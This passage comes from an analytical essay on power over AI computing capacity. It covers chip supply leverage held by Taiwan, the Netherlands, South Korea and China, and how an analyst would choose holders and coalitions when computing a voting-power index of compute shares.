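The difference could matter soon because compute is growing fast. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, two thirds of the chips in use a year from now would be ones manufacturers have yet to deliver. A halt in Taiwan would reduce deliveries within months. A Dutch refusal to sell more machines would take longer to reduce them, since chipmakers could keep using the machines they have, although these need servicing and spare parts.

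The simple unanimity game overstates this leverage in some ways. Perhaps a tenth of leading-edge production would remain without Taiwan, so its veto is not absolute. The United States claims the right to restrict foreign products made with American technology, which includes much of the world's chipmaking equipment, and Taiwan depends on American weapons for its defence. The Netherlands or Taiwan might therefore lose more than it gained by threatening to stop supplying the United States. The game also understates South Korea's importance. South Korea would be a dummy because Micron could supply some memory, even though losing the Korean companies would cut world output severely.

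China also has leverage because it processes critical minerals. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, some of which chipmakers use, and suspended them the next month after Trump and Xi Jinping reached a deal. China has about a tenth of the world's compute, and an index based on compute shares does not measure this bargaining power.

### Choosing the holders and coalitions

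Before calculating an index, an analyst has to decide what the contest is about and how long it would last. The analyst should then assign each chip to whoever could direct it to that purpose within that time. The table gives four cases.

| Contest | Holders | Chips to count for each holder | Coalitions to allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the next model within a few months | laboratories | those it uses and can move to training | partners with an actual agreement to pool |
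| A commercial break lasting a year | owners and laboratories | those it can still use after notice periods expire | partners whose contracts run through the year |
| A conflict between states | governments | those it can legally and physically direct | alliances, with companies as members of their state's bloc |
| Growth over several years | suppliers and states | likely deliveries in place of current stock | groups that include every indispensable supplier |

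The index should not give a party a chip's full weight if that party can stop the chip from working but cannot use it for its own purposes. Amazon could switch off the Trainium chips that Anthropic rents, but it would not gain Anthropic's models by doing so. It is better to record Amazon's veto separately, just as Coleman separates the power to prevent from the power to initiate. Counting the chips for both companies would make the shares add up to more than 100%.

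The analyst can then treat holders that must act together as one, or use Owen's prior unions to keep track of each member's share of the power. The analyst can also remove coalitions that could not form, such as any that contains two rivals who would never cooperate. Each removal needs evidence about law, contracts or past behaviour, and an analyst who is unsure should calculate the index with and without the removal.

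These choices can matter more than any uncertainty in the number of chips. The largest holder has about 78% of the world's compute if the US government can direct every chip that American companies own, but at most 25% if it can direct none of them.
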